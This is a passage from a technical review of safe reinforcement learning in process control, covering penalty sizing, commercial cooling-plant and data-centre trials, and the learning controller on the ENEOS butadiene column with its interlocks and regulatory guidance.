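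The bound allows a rough check of the reactor's penalty. The discount factor is 0.9, and I assume that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 10, ignoring the error-reduction term. A single penalty of 1,000 is then enough if the reactor passes 400 K within 22 steps, or 11 hours, of the unsafe action. If the range is widened to −20 to 20 to allow for error reductions, the limit falls to 10 steps, or 5 hours. A runaway probably takes less time than that once it begins, but the excess initiator that caused it may have entered the tank hours earlier. So 1,000 is probably large enough for a perfect learner that knows everything about the reactor's state, but the learners in the study were imperfect and did not have complete knowledge of the state.

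When damage develops slowly, penalising an earlier state is better than making the penalty much larger. Massiani and colleagues advise this when the earlier state inevitably leads to the later one. In the table, detecting the problem 400 steps sooner reduces C from 151 to 1.7. In the reactor, lowering the limit from 400 K to just above 365 K would make the penalty come much sooner after the mistake. For corrosion, a designer could penalise the acidity or temperature that causes it.

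Raising the discount factor also reduces the penalty needed, up to a point. With γ at 0.999, a delay of 500 steps needs a single penalty of about 650 instead of 15,120. But a longer planning horizon can make failure more attractive if safe operation means a long series of negative rewards, because failure ends them. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point a second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point a second while falling off the near end. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4,405 for a planning horizon of 0.1 seconds, 4.4 for 1 second and 5.4 for 10 seconds.

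### What an oversized penalty costs

The theorem lets a designer skip the calculation and choose an enormous penalty only if the program finds the exact optimum. Real programs approximate values with neural networks, and one huge number among many small ones can spoil the estimates. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can make learning updates more erratic and the resulting behaviour too cautious. When Thomas and colleagues tried different values of C on simulated robots, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

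In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 in two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side. In the other, a drone flies a loop that would take it through a 3-metre ceiling. For each method, they trained ten controllers and tested each controller in 1,000 runs.

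| Task | Method | Runs with no violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty made the vehicle safe but doubled its error. Yun and colleagues' method was equally safe with half the error, so safety did not require the extra error. The penalty made good safe behaviour hard to find, even though in theory it should leave the best safe controller unchanged. With the drone, the penalty also left about ten violations in 10,000 runs.

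Like the 2008 approach to gas turbines, Yun and colleagues' method allows only actions from which a backup policy can still recover. Its guarantee requires an accurate model of the system, whereas designing a penalty does not.

Another response is to look for the smallest penalty that works. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tried a range of penalties in a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Agents walked into the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to train when it was large. Their program estimates a suitable penalty as it learns, by taking the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. In a harder simulated navigation task, agents trained this way failed far less often than those trained with three standard methods, two of which used explicit safety constraints. However, they earned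 less reward and took very cautious routes.

The method treats all failures as equally bad and applies only to failures that end the run. A process plant has many kinds of failure, and a batch that misses its specification should not carry the same penalty as a burst vessel. The program also has to enter unsafe states to adjust its penalty, so it needs a simulator.

### When no controller can avoid all risk

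The proofs for fixed penalties assume a plant without randomness. With random disturbances, even the safest controller sometimes incurs the penalty, so the penalty must be large enough to make a riskier policy score worse than a safer one. To do this, it must exceed the riskier policy's extra reward divided by its extra probability of damage. If the extra reward is 5, the penalty must exceed 500 when the risk rises from 1% to 2%, but 5,000 when it rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

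Nangue Tasse and colleagues build this into their formula for a sufficient penalty:

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

D is the longest a run can be expected to last. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 in the paper's examples without randomness and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome. In one example, each step gives a reward of −1, the hazard is one step away and the goal is two steps away. Walking into the hazard then gives the highest total reward unless the penalty exceeds 2, which matches the formula. If randomness lowered K to 0.2, the penalty would have to be five times as large for the same D.

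They also state, too strongly, that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe in every task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and nothing is random, the best policy avoids the hazard without any penalty. The formula is more useful for finding a penalty that is large enough for every task with rewards in a given range.

Even a sufficient penalty only minimises the chance of failure in a random world. In the lava grid, failures became more common as the agent's movements became more random, although the program increased the penalty in response. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random systems, but it requires unsafe actions to be clearly riskier than safe ones. Their definitions separate the two by a single cut-off, so an action just above it is hardly riskier than one just below, and no finite penalty meets the condition.

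Geibel and Wysotzki's complaint that the remaining risk cannot be worked out from the size of the penalty also applies here. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best controller always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of these two controllers is equally good, so no penalty reliably produces a small but nonzero risk. Where no controller can guarantee safety, they expect penalties to reduce performance. With a large enough penalty, a controller would give up almost any amount of production to remove a tiny remaining risk, and it may never start the reactor if that is the safest policy.

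### Keeping options open

A penalty can make a controller safe in the exact plant it trained on but still leave it running the plant at the edge of the viability kernel, where a valve that opens slightly too far could push the plant out. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that a common training technique moves the controller away from this edge.

The technique, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus for varying the choice of action. A number called the temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. (It has nothing to do with heat.) The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

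exp(Q/α)

where Q now includes future bonuses. Near a forbidden region, many actions are ruled out and the controller has less room to vary its choices. It therefore earns more by staying where many actions are safe.

This formula gives every action a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe. Suppose a penalty leaves an unsafe action with a value 10 below that of the only alternative. At a temperature of 1, the controller chooses the unsafe action about once in 22,000 times. At a temperature of 5, it does so 12% of the time. The penalty must therefore grow with the temperature.

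Massiani and colleagues proved that the most likely action in each state is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite value. Engineers can therefore train with the random policy in a simulator and then always use its most likely action on the plant. The proof again assumes a plant without randomness, but the researchers also tested in experiments what happens when the actions go slightly wrong.

In one experiment, a controller had to lean a pendulum towards 40° without letting it fall past 90°. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop without falling over. Massiani and colleagues trained the controllers without disturbances, then added random errors to every action. The table shows how often the controllers avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs. Errors of ±2 for the pendulum are as large as its controller's strongest action, and errors of ±0.5 for the robot are half as large as its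 controller's strongest action.

| Temperature α in training | Pendulum, errors up to ±1 | Pendulum, errors up to ±2 | Hopping robot, errors up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 95% |

The improvement reduced performance on the task. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from its target, and the robot hopped more slowly. In some training runs the robot learned to stand still, which kept it safe and earned it the reward for staying upright.

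The errors in these tests affected only the controller's actions. A chemical plant also has outside disturbances, such as a change in the feed, and the tests do not show whether a high temperature in training would protect against those. An engineer would also have to check that the controller still made enough product, because a reactor that idles safely fails at its task, as the robot did when it stood still.

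## Commercial building cooling: limits enforced on live equipment

The reactor and robot controllers learned in simulators, where a violation harms nobody. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learning controller on two working plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. They found it very hard to get the people who knew the plants to specify penalties for violations, so they left the limits out of the reward and checked every action against them.

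### Cold water for the least electricity

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through a building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The chillers move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, normally determine which machines run and at what set-points.

The learning controller took over from these rules and left the feedback loops below them in place. Every five minutes it sent the plant 12 values, including a water temperature for each chiller, a flow rate for the condenser pumps, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the electricity the plant used in those five minutes.

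A reward threshold would be useless for defining fatal states here. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when everything in the plant is switched off, even though the building then overheats, and it is lowest on hot, busy afternoons when the plant is working as it should.

### Checking 100,000 actions every five minutes

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities such as temperatures and flows. It can guarantee that it respects a limit on an action, for example a maximum chiller set-point of 42°F (5.6°C), by never proposing a higher value. Measured quantities also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the controller has to predict whether an action will break a limit such as a maximum supply water temperature of 45°F (7.2°C).

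At each step the program generated up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained on the same records from different starting points, then predicted the plant's energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited measurement over the next 15 minutes. The program rejected a candidate if, for any upper limit u,

μ + σ > u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. If the networks predict supply water at 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the action passes a limit of 45. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the program rejects it.

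The controller usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. On 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, it explored by favouring actions whose energy use the networks disagreed about. Disagreement about a limit always counted against an action, even during exploration.

The margin σ covers only errors on which the networks disagree. Ten networks that were trained on the same unrepresentative records can all be wrong in the same direction, and σ will then be small.

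### Returning control to the rules

The Sequence of Operations was the backup policy and controlled the plant by default. The learning controller could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the Sequence of Operations if the learning controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or had no acceptable action left. Luo and colleagues and the building management provider could also disconnect the learning controller by hand if its recommendations worried them. Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

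The 2008 gas turbine method switches to its backup policy before the turbine reaches a state it can't recover from. At the cooling plants, a takeover could happen after a violation. That is acceptable when the result is a warm shop, and the managers permitted small violations.

### Nine and thirteen per cent

The learning controller and the rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch, grouped the rest by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared only hours within the same group. The learning controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the saving against an average plant may be larger.

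The controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the machines ran near full capacity, so it had fewer choices. It also learned to run the cooling towers harder than rule-based control did, which used more electricity in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

The controller met the measured limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did, although the paper's introduction describes these savings as achieved "while satisfying system constraints". Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. In effect, the managers accepted a chance constraint, which has to hold only with a certain probability, but they didn't state that probability.

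### Records in which nothing varied

The rules had produced less than a year of records, and many actions hardly varied in them because the rules always respond to the same conditions in the same way. Networks trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their output looked accurate, but the controller could not use it to compare 100,000 actions because the predictions did not depend on the action.

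The remedy was to give the networks only 50 of the 176 available measurements and to train them only on data from days when the learning controller ran the equipment. The second change discarded about ten times as much data as it kept. Only about 300 new records arrived each day, and the facility manager expected the controller to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks.

The usual measure of accuracy hadn't revealed the fault, and there was no good simulator, so the team needed another way to judge a model before using it. They wrote down a few dozen relationships that engineers knew to be true and tested whether each new model reproduced them. For instance, at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), running two chillers takes more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. A model's average score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying it, though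 the tests can't check a relationship that nobody has thought of.

### Faulty sensors

Some sensors sent no data, stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Others used different units from the limits, which could disable a limit without anyone noticing. If a sensor reported in Celsius, water at 15°C (59°F) would wrongly pass an upper limit of 45°F. The program filled short gaps with recent readings, and engineers repaired or dropped other faulty data. They found some faults only after the plant had disconnected the controller.

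Sensors also drift. At one point a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, which the limit applied to. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main thermometer would show 45°F, exactly at the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy, but it is safe only if the main thermometer is accurate. If that thermometer was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same set-point would send out water above the limit until the model adapted.

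### Limits that move

In cold weather, some plants can cool their water without running the chillers' compressors, which is called free cooling. Different actions and limits apply in each mode. At one site, the controller could set the water temperature as low as 40°F with the compressors running, but no lower than 42°F in free cooling. The controller always produced values for both modes, and the plant used only those for the current mode.

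Other limits moved continuously. One capped a temperature at 3 degrees above a reference value, which varied linearly between two values as another measurement changed. The temperature also had a fixed maximum. For example, if the reference value fell from 50°F when it was 60°F outdoors to 44°F when it was 80°F outdoors, the limit would be 50°F on a 70-degree morning and 47°F on an 80-degree afternoon. Water at 49°F would exceed the limit only in the afternoon.

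Facility managers had never had to write down such limits in full. They could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but listing every limit in advance was much harder. Several times the limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. In other cases, the team relaxed the limits after noticing that the conventional controller was taking sensible actions that the learning controller was forbidden to take.

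### Effects that take hours or weeks

A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. Switching off a chiller affects cooling for much longer, because the plant may not turn a chiller on or off more than once every two hours. Before stopping one, the controller must predict whether the others can meet demand for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, and left the other actions to the learned model. They also did not let the learning controller choose the order in which chillers start, because that order affects how evenly the chillers wear over several weeks.

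They could not measure how much any of these remedies helped. A fair test would have needed two versions of the controller running for months under similar conditions.

### Correcting an action instead of rejecting it

Generating and testing thousands of candidate actions is slow, and it fails if none is acceptable. Paduraru had earlier worked on a method that repairs a single proposed action. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a safety layer between the policy and the plant. The layer changes each action as little as possible to keep a measured quantity within its limit.

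The layer predicts the quantity with a simple model:

next value = c + g × a

Here c is the present value, a is the action and g is the effect of one unit of action. A neural network estimates g from the plant's state, so the effect can differ between a cool morning and a hot afternoon. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer replaces the action with

new a = a − λg, where λ = (c + ga − C)/g²

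Suppose a server room is at 26.0 degrees with a limit of 27.0, and each unit of action reduces cooling enough to warm the room by 0.5 degrees. If the policy proposes an action of 3, the predicted temperature is 26.0 + 1.5 = 27.5, which is 0.5 too high. So λ is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the corrected action is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, which lowers the predicted temperature to 27.0. The layer would have left a proposed action of 1 unchanged.

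When there are several actions, the layer puts most of the correction on those with the largest effect. The result depends on the units, because someone has to decide whether a one-degree change in a set-point counts as much as a 100-gallon-a-minute change in a flow. The formula also assumes that actions need correcting for only one limit at a time, so a chiller plant with 24 measured limits may need a slower, general solver. The layer works only for actions that vary continuously and cannot correct a decision to switch a chiller on or off.

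Dalal and colleagues name data-centre cooling as a use for the method, but they tested it only in simulation. A ball followed a target inside a box in two tasks, and a spaceship steered between walls in two others. Controllers with the safety layer never broke a limit during training, in any of ten repetitions of each task. Controllers that were instead penalised for coming close to a wall still broke limits many times, however wide the penalised strip. In the spaceship tasks, only the controller with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

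The record of zero violations excludes a preliminary stage, in which the program learned g by taking random actions in 1,000 runs per task. Each run ended if the program broke a limit. On a real plant, this stage would need limits set well inside the dangerous ones and a backup policy ready to take over. Dalal and colleagues also tried holding one random action throughout each run, which made the model's predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse. Similarly, models trained on the chiller plants' unvarying records predicted well but did not capture the effects of actions.

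### Why one step may not be enough

The layer predicts only one step ahead. Suppose now that each unit of action warms the room by 0.1 degrees immediately and by another 0.4 degrees one step later. The layer predicts 26.3 degrees for an action of 3 and allows it. At the next step, with the room at 26.3 degrees, it would allow an action as large as 7, although the 1.2 degrees of delayed warming from the first action would bring the room to 27.5 even with an action of zero.

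Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing limits at every step may be impossible when actions have long-term effects. They expect the method to suit physical systems in which one or a few corrections are enough, and they leave some slack for inertia. The spaceship's corrections began 0.05 units from the wall of a corridor 1 unit wide. A slower plant needs more slack, and a designer can't choose the amount without knowing how long the delay is.

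A second weakness is that the model always predicts no change when the action is zero. If the servers in a room at 26.8 degrees suddenly get busier, the room may warm to 27.4 on its own, but the layer would not intervene because the model would predict a steady 26.8.

Researchers have since proposed similar corrections for data centres. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) presents heat-flow equations as a safety layer that would reduce violations but might not eliminate them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It also tests each policy in a detailed simulation of the site before use, which could reveal delayed effects if the simulation is accurate.

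### Two thousand hours in a working data centre

The most detailed recent trial used no such layer. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues used a learned policy to control the fans and water valves that cool two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Four of the authors work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the study. The policy learned entirely from 15 to 20 months of records for each room, and the team inspected its recommendations before connecting it. The operator first let it control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all of them.

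The air entering the servers had to stay below 25°C. This limit appeared in the reward as a gradual penalty, proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

for each temperature sensor. The expression is 0.01 at 20°C, 0.31 at 24°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so the penalty starts before the limit and never becomes overwhelming. In a small test room with 22 servers, multiplying its weight by 5 or 10 hardly changed the energy use, and the temperature stayed within a stricter limit of 22°C in every case.

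The table shows the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers.

| Room | PID control | Learned policy, 4 units | Learned policy, 6 units | Learned policy, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3–4.4 | 3.6–3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The 14 to 21% saving that Zhan and colleagues report for the cooling system is in the fans and other parts of the room units, and comes to about 1% of the servers' electricity. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. The steady chilled-water pump speed and incoming water temperature are reassuring, but neither measures the chillers' electricity use. The results for all units come from short runs, one day in room A and just over two days in room B.

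The team saw no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours. If each hour counts as an independent test, the confidence bound used earlier for the bioreactor still allows about 20 hours of violations a year. The system averages each action with the previous four to keep the controls smooth. At five-minute intervals, a sudden command for full cooling therefore takes 20 minutes to reach full strength, which could matter in an emergency.

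Operators' own accounts are less detailed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. Meta trained the policy in a simulator because learning on the live site could overheat the servers. The policy sets only the airflow, and the permitted ranges of temperature and humidity stay fixed. Meta reports that the pilot site used 20% less fan energy and 4% less water, and in 2024 it was extending the system to other data centres.

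Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The survey treats the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting installation.

### Savings that move next door

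A trial can overstate its savings if it measures only the part of a building that it controls. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a small building in which a new controller ran one quarter of the floor area during a cold spell. The controller cut that zone's heating bill by $1.83 over five days by letting the zone cool. But heat then flowed in from the rest of the building, where heating cost $1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved $0.62. If the controlled room has no outside walls and energy prices are steady, the building saves nothing.

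Of the 80 trials in commercial buildings that they draw on, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the others explicitly corrected for this flow of heat. Zhan and colleagues avoided the error within each server room by counting all the cooling units, including those they did not control. At the Trane sites, the reward counted only the chiller plant. If the controller sent out warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building might have used more electricity, which the reported savings of 9% and 13% would not have included.

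Trials on live equipment remain a small part of the research. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of studies of learning controllers for buildings had reached a real building. It also describes a controller that ran a real building for a two-month cooling season and held the temperature 68% better than the best set of fixed rules, without using more energy. In simulation, the same controller had used 29% more energy than an ideal model predictive controller. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

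In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), most data-centre operators said they would let AI analyse sensor data or predict maintenance, but would not let it control equipment. Their caution is understandable, because the saving may equal 1% of the servers' electricity, while an overheated room can take a customer's service offline. According to Uptime Institute's *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (2025), some of the most advanced pilots are at cloud companies and firms that rent out data-centre space, which can repeat a successful project across many sites.

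## ENEOS butadiene column: damage limits kept outside the learning controller

Butadiene is a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber, and a leak can kill people. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learning controller has operated two of the valves used to purify it since 2022. ENEOS Materials runs the plant, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the controller. The companies' engineers restricted the settings it could choose and left the plant's alarms and interlocks in place, rather than making the controller responsible for preventing damage.

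### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The plant uses distillation columns to separate butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures, so the column needs a steady liquid level and careful heating. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with comments from plant staff, changes in the level can spoil the product and excess steam wastes energy. Waste heat can replace some of the steam, but rain or snow can suddenly upset the balance.

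ENEOS Materials chose the column for reinforcement learning because the conventional controllers that ran most of the plant could not manage it well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said in a 2026 talk that it did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa.

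### Six months of entering settings by hand

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa built a simulator of the process, where the learning program did its trial and error. Engineers then compared the resulting policy with past records and live data. Their questions included how the policy would have responded to past problems and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If the engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it further.

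For the next six months, the controller only proposed settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. The controller began controlling the valves directly in January 2022.

| Stage | Who moved the valves | What the stage could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The controller, in simulation | Errors in the simulator |
| Past records | Operators, at the time | What would have followed the controller's own settings |
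| Hand entry | Operators, using proposals they accepted | How the controller would recover from a proposal they rejected |
| Direct control for 35 days | The controller | Rare faults and other seasons |

If the controller made a proposal every 15 minutes, operators reviewed about 17,500 proposals in six months. The public accounts do not include the number they rejected. That number would be the best available evidence of how often the controller would have made mistakes on its own.

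The long trial was also meant to gain the operators' support. *スマート保安事例集*, a collection of cases from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), describes workshops for everyone involved. Yokogawa and JSR advise answering worries, such as those about product quality, one by one.

### Thirty-five days, then four years

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours. ENEOS Materials reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. The test resumed after a scheduled shutdown and eventually covered almost a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, without problems caused by the model, according to Sakura.

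The companies also report a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. Yokogawa (2023) gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. The companies did not report a trial like the one at the cooling plants, where the old and new controllers ran on alternate days. Weather is a less likely explanation for the saving because the controller ran for a year, but changes in the feed or the equipment could still account for part of it.

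Plant staff say the controller works within ±5% of the target level, and they would like to reach ±2%. This band is for product quality and steady operation, and the companies do not describe it as a damage limit.

All these results come from the operator and the supplier, in press releases, a customer case study and sponsored coverage. Even if they are accurate, they are weak evidence about rare accidents. At 99% confidence, four years without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 1.15 a year. That limit is useful for a fault that spoils a batch, but the acceptable rate for an explosion is thousands of times lower.

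### What the reward might contain

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Dynamic policy programming discourages large changes from one version of the policy to the next, which makes learning more stable when data are scarce. The word "factorial" refers to splitting the choice of action into parts. If each of ten valves has five possible moves, a program that can treat the valves separately has to learn about only 50 moves instead of nearly 10 million combinations.

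Later work by the same group also focuses on large plants with many sensors and valves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tests a related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) aim for a policy that keeps improving even when engineers choose the algorithm's settings badly. Improvement here means a higher return, which does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits, since a policy might increase its return by running the plant closer to a limit.

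The companies' accounts of the column do not include a reward formula. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted in the 2023 announcement, stresses the value of building process-control knowledge into the reward but gives no details. The reward may include a penalty for approaching a dangerous level, or it may cover only level, quality and energy. In the second case, training could produce a policy that saves steam by running close to an interlock. The program would learn to avoid the interlock only if the simulator included it and the reward reflected the lost production.

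### Limits on the valves and limits on the level

The companies' safety plans appear in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), published by the Japanese ministries responsible for industry, fire safety and labour. The controller must not cause conditions beyond the equipment's allowable operating specifications, so the companies planned to restrict the range of its output. In that design, an operator still decided whether to use each setting.

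The restriction became more important when the controller began moving the valves itself. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier": rule-based limits applied to the controller, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

Limits on a controller's output do not guarantee a safe liquid level. Suppose a controller can set a drain valve anywhere from 30% to 60% open, and at 30% the column's level rises by half a percentage point a minute. Keeping the valve at 30% would raise the level from 50% to 80% in an hour without breaking the output limits. An alarm or interlock that measures the level can detect this if its sensor works.

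The council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) make the same distinction. They separate external safety mechanisms, which correct or block the controller's output as the rule-based limits do, from independent safety-related systems, such as interlocks, which protect the equipment whatever the controller does.

This arrangement also means the learning program needs no definition of a fatal transition. Engineers define the forbidden region separately, but they must still set the interlocks to act before the plant reaches a supercritical state.

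### Operators who asked before stopping it

During the 35-day run, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. Staff later said that the operators had grown comfortable with it and could even learn from its unusual choices.

The companies were trying to demonstrate continuous operation, and operators who wanted to intervene called to ask a colleague first. The absence of manual takeovers may therefore reflect the operators' restraint as well as the controller's performance. The case study does not report what the callers were told.

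An operator who has to ask permission may stop the controller too late to help. Unfamiliar valve movements are also hard to judge, because good and faulty adjustments can look equally strange at first. A plant could give operators standing authority to stop the controller for any reason and also list conditions in which they must stop it, such as a level staying outside its usual band for a set time. Managers would then have to accept some unnecessary stops and avoid setting targets for how long the controller runs without interruption.

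### Separate equipment for control and safety

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems use sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set value. The standard requires them to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault there does not disable the protection.

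Its reliability grades, called safety integrity levels, run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A safety function that rarely has to act may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed at level 1, and between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times at level 2. The Japanese guidelines do not allow a machine-learning component to be rated level 2 or higher. They also treat a group of networks that together produce one result as a single component, so the ten networks in the cooling plants' controller would not count as ten independent safeguards.

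The guidelines relax the requirements on learning software when an external mechanism checks its output, and may impose no safety requirement on it at all when an independent safety-related system is present. This is reasonable if the controller rarely needs that protection. Roughly,

accidents per year = times the interlock is needed per year × probability that it fails

Suppose an interlock fails one time in 100 and the plant needs it once every ten years. The expected rate is then one accident in 1,000 years. If a new controller saves steam by running closer to the limit, and the plant then needs the interlock every year, the rate rises to one in 100 years, although the interlock has not changed. The number of alarms and trips before and after the change would therefore be an important safety result, but the companies' accounts of the column do not include it.

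Sharing a sensor can do similar harm. Suppose one in ten of the original dangerous events starts when a level sensor reads too low, and the interlock uses the same sensor. The interlock will miss all of those events and fail in 1% of the others. The accident rate rises from one in 1,000 years to about one in 92.

The council's guidelines cover only the reliability of the learning component, and an identical controller in another plant needs a new assessment. The Yokkaichi project is also not a fully independent test of the guidelines, because a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager who helped to start it had worked together on the committee that wrote guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety for the ministry.

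### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

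The staged introduction at Yokkaichi fits the agencies' recommendation to test away from the live plant first. Direct control fits the guidance less well because the operators now monitor the column instead of approving each setting. The agencies do not forbid direct control, but for systems that actively update control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

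CISA and its partners also recommend predefined thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when the AI's performance becomes unacceptable. Yokogawa and JSR planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned, but the public descriptions do not include an automatic threshold. Automatic fallback would help if a fault developed overnight while an operator was dealing with another problem. However, it would need a safe control mode to switch to, which is difficult to provide when the alternative is manual control.

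The guidance is much stricter about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The Yokkaichi controller is a different kind of software, but the agencies' warnings about unexplained decisions and gradual loss of accuracy apply to it too. The agencies also note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in such plants, and that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) addresses the subject directly, but it is a technical report, which informs engineers without setting binding requirements.

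### Who may change a limit

In the 35-day trial, JSR set the control problem, assessed safety and considered what protection the plant needed, while Yokogawa built and maintained the controller. This left the safety assessment to the company that knew the equipment and would suffer the consequences of an accident. The published accounts do not say who may now change the rule-based limits or how often anyone reviews them.

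Widening those limits may let the controller save more steam, but it also allows settings that nobody has tested. If the people responsible for energy costs can widen the limits on their own, they can treat them as another adjustment for improving performance. It would be safer to require approval from someone responsible for plant safety, followed by another period of hand-entered settings.

Plants already have methods for reviewing such changes, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what would happen if a flow, level or temperature departed from its intended value. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a note from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), explains that the 2021 edition clarified how the assessment of AI relates to HAZOP and similar studies.

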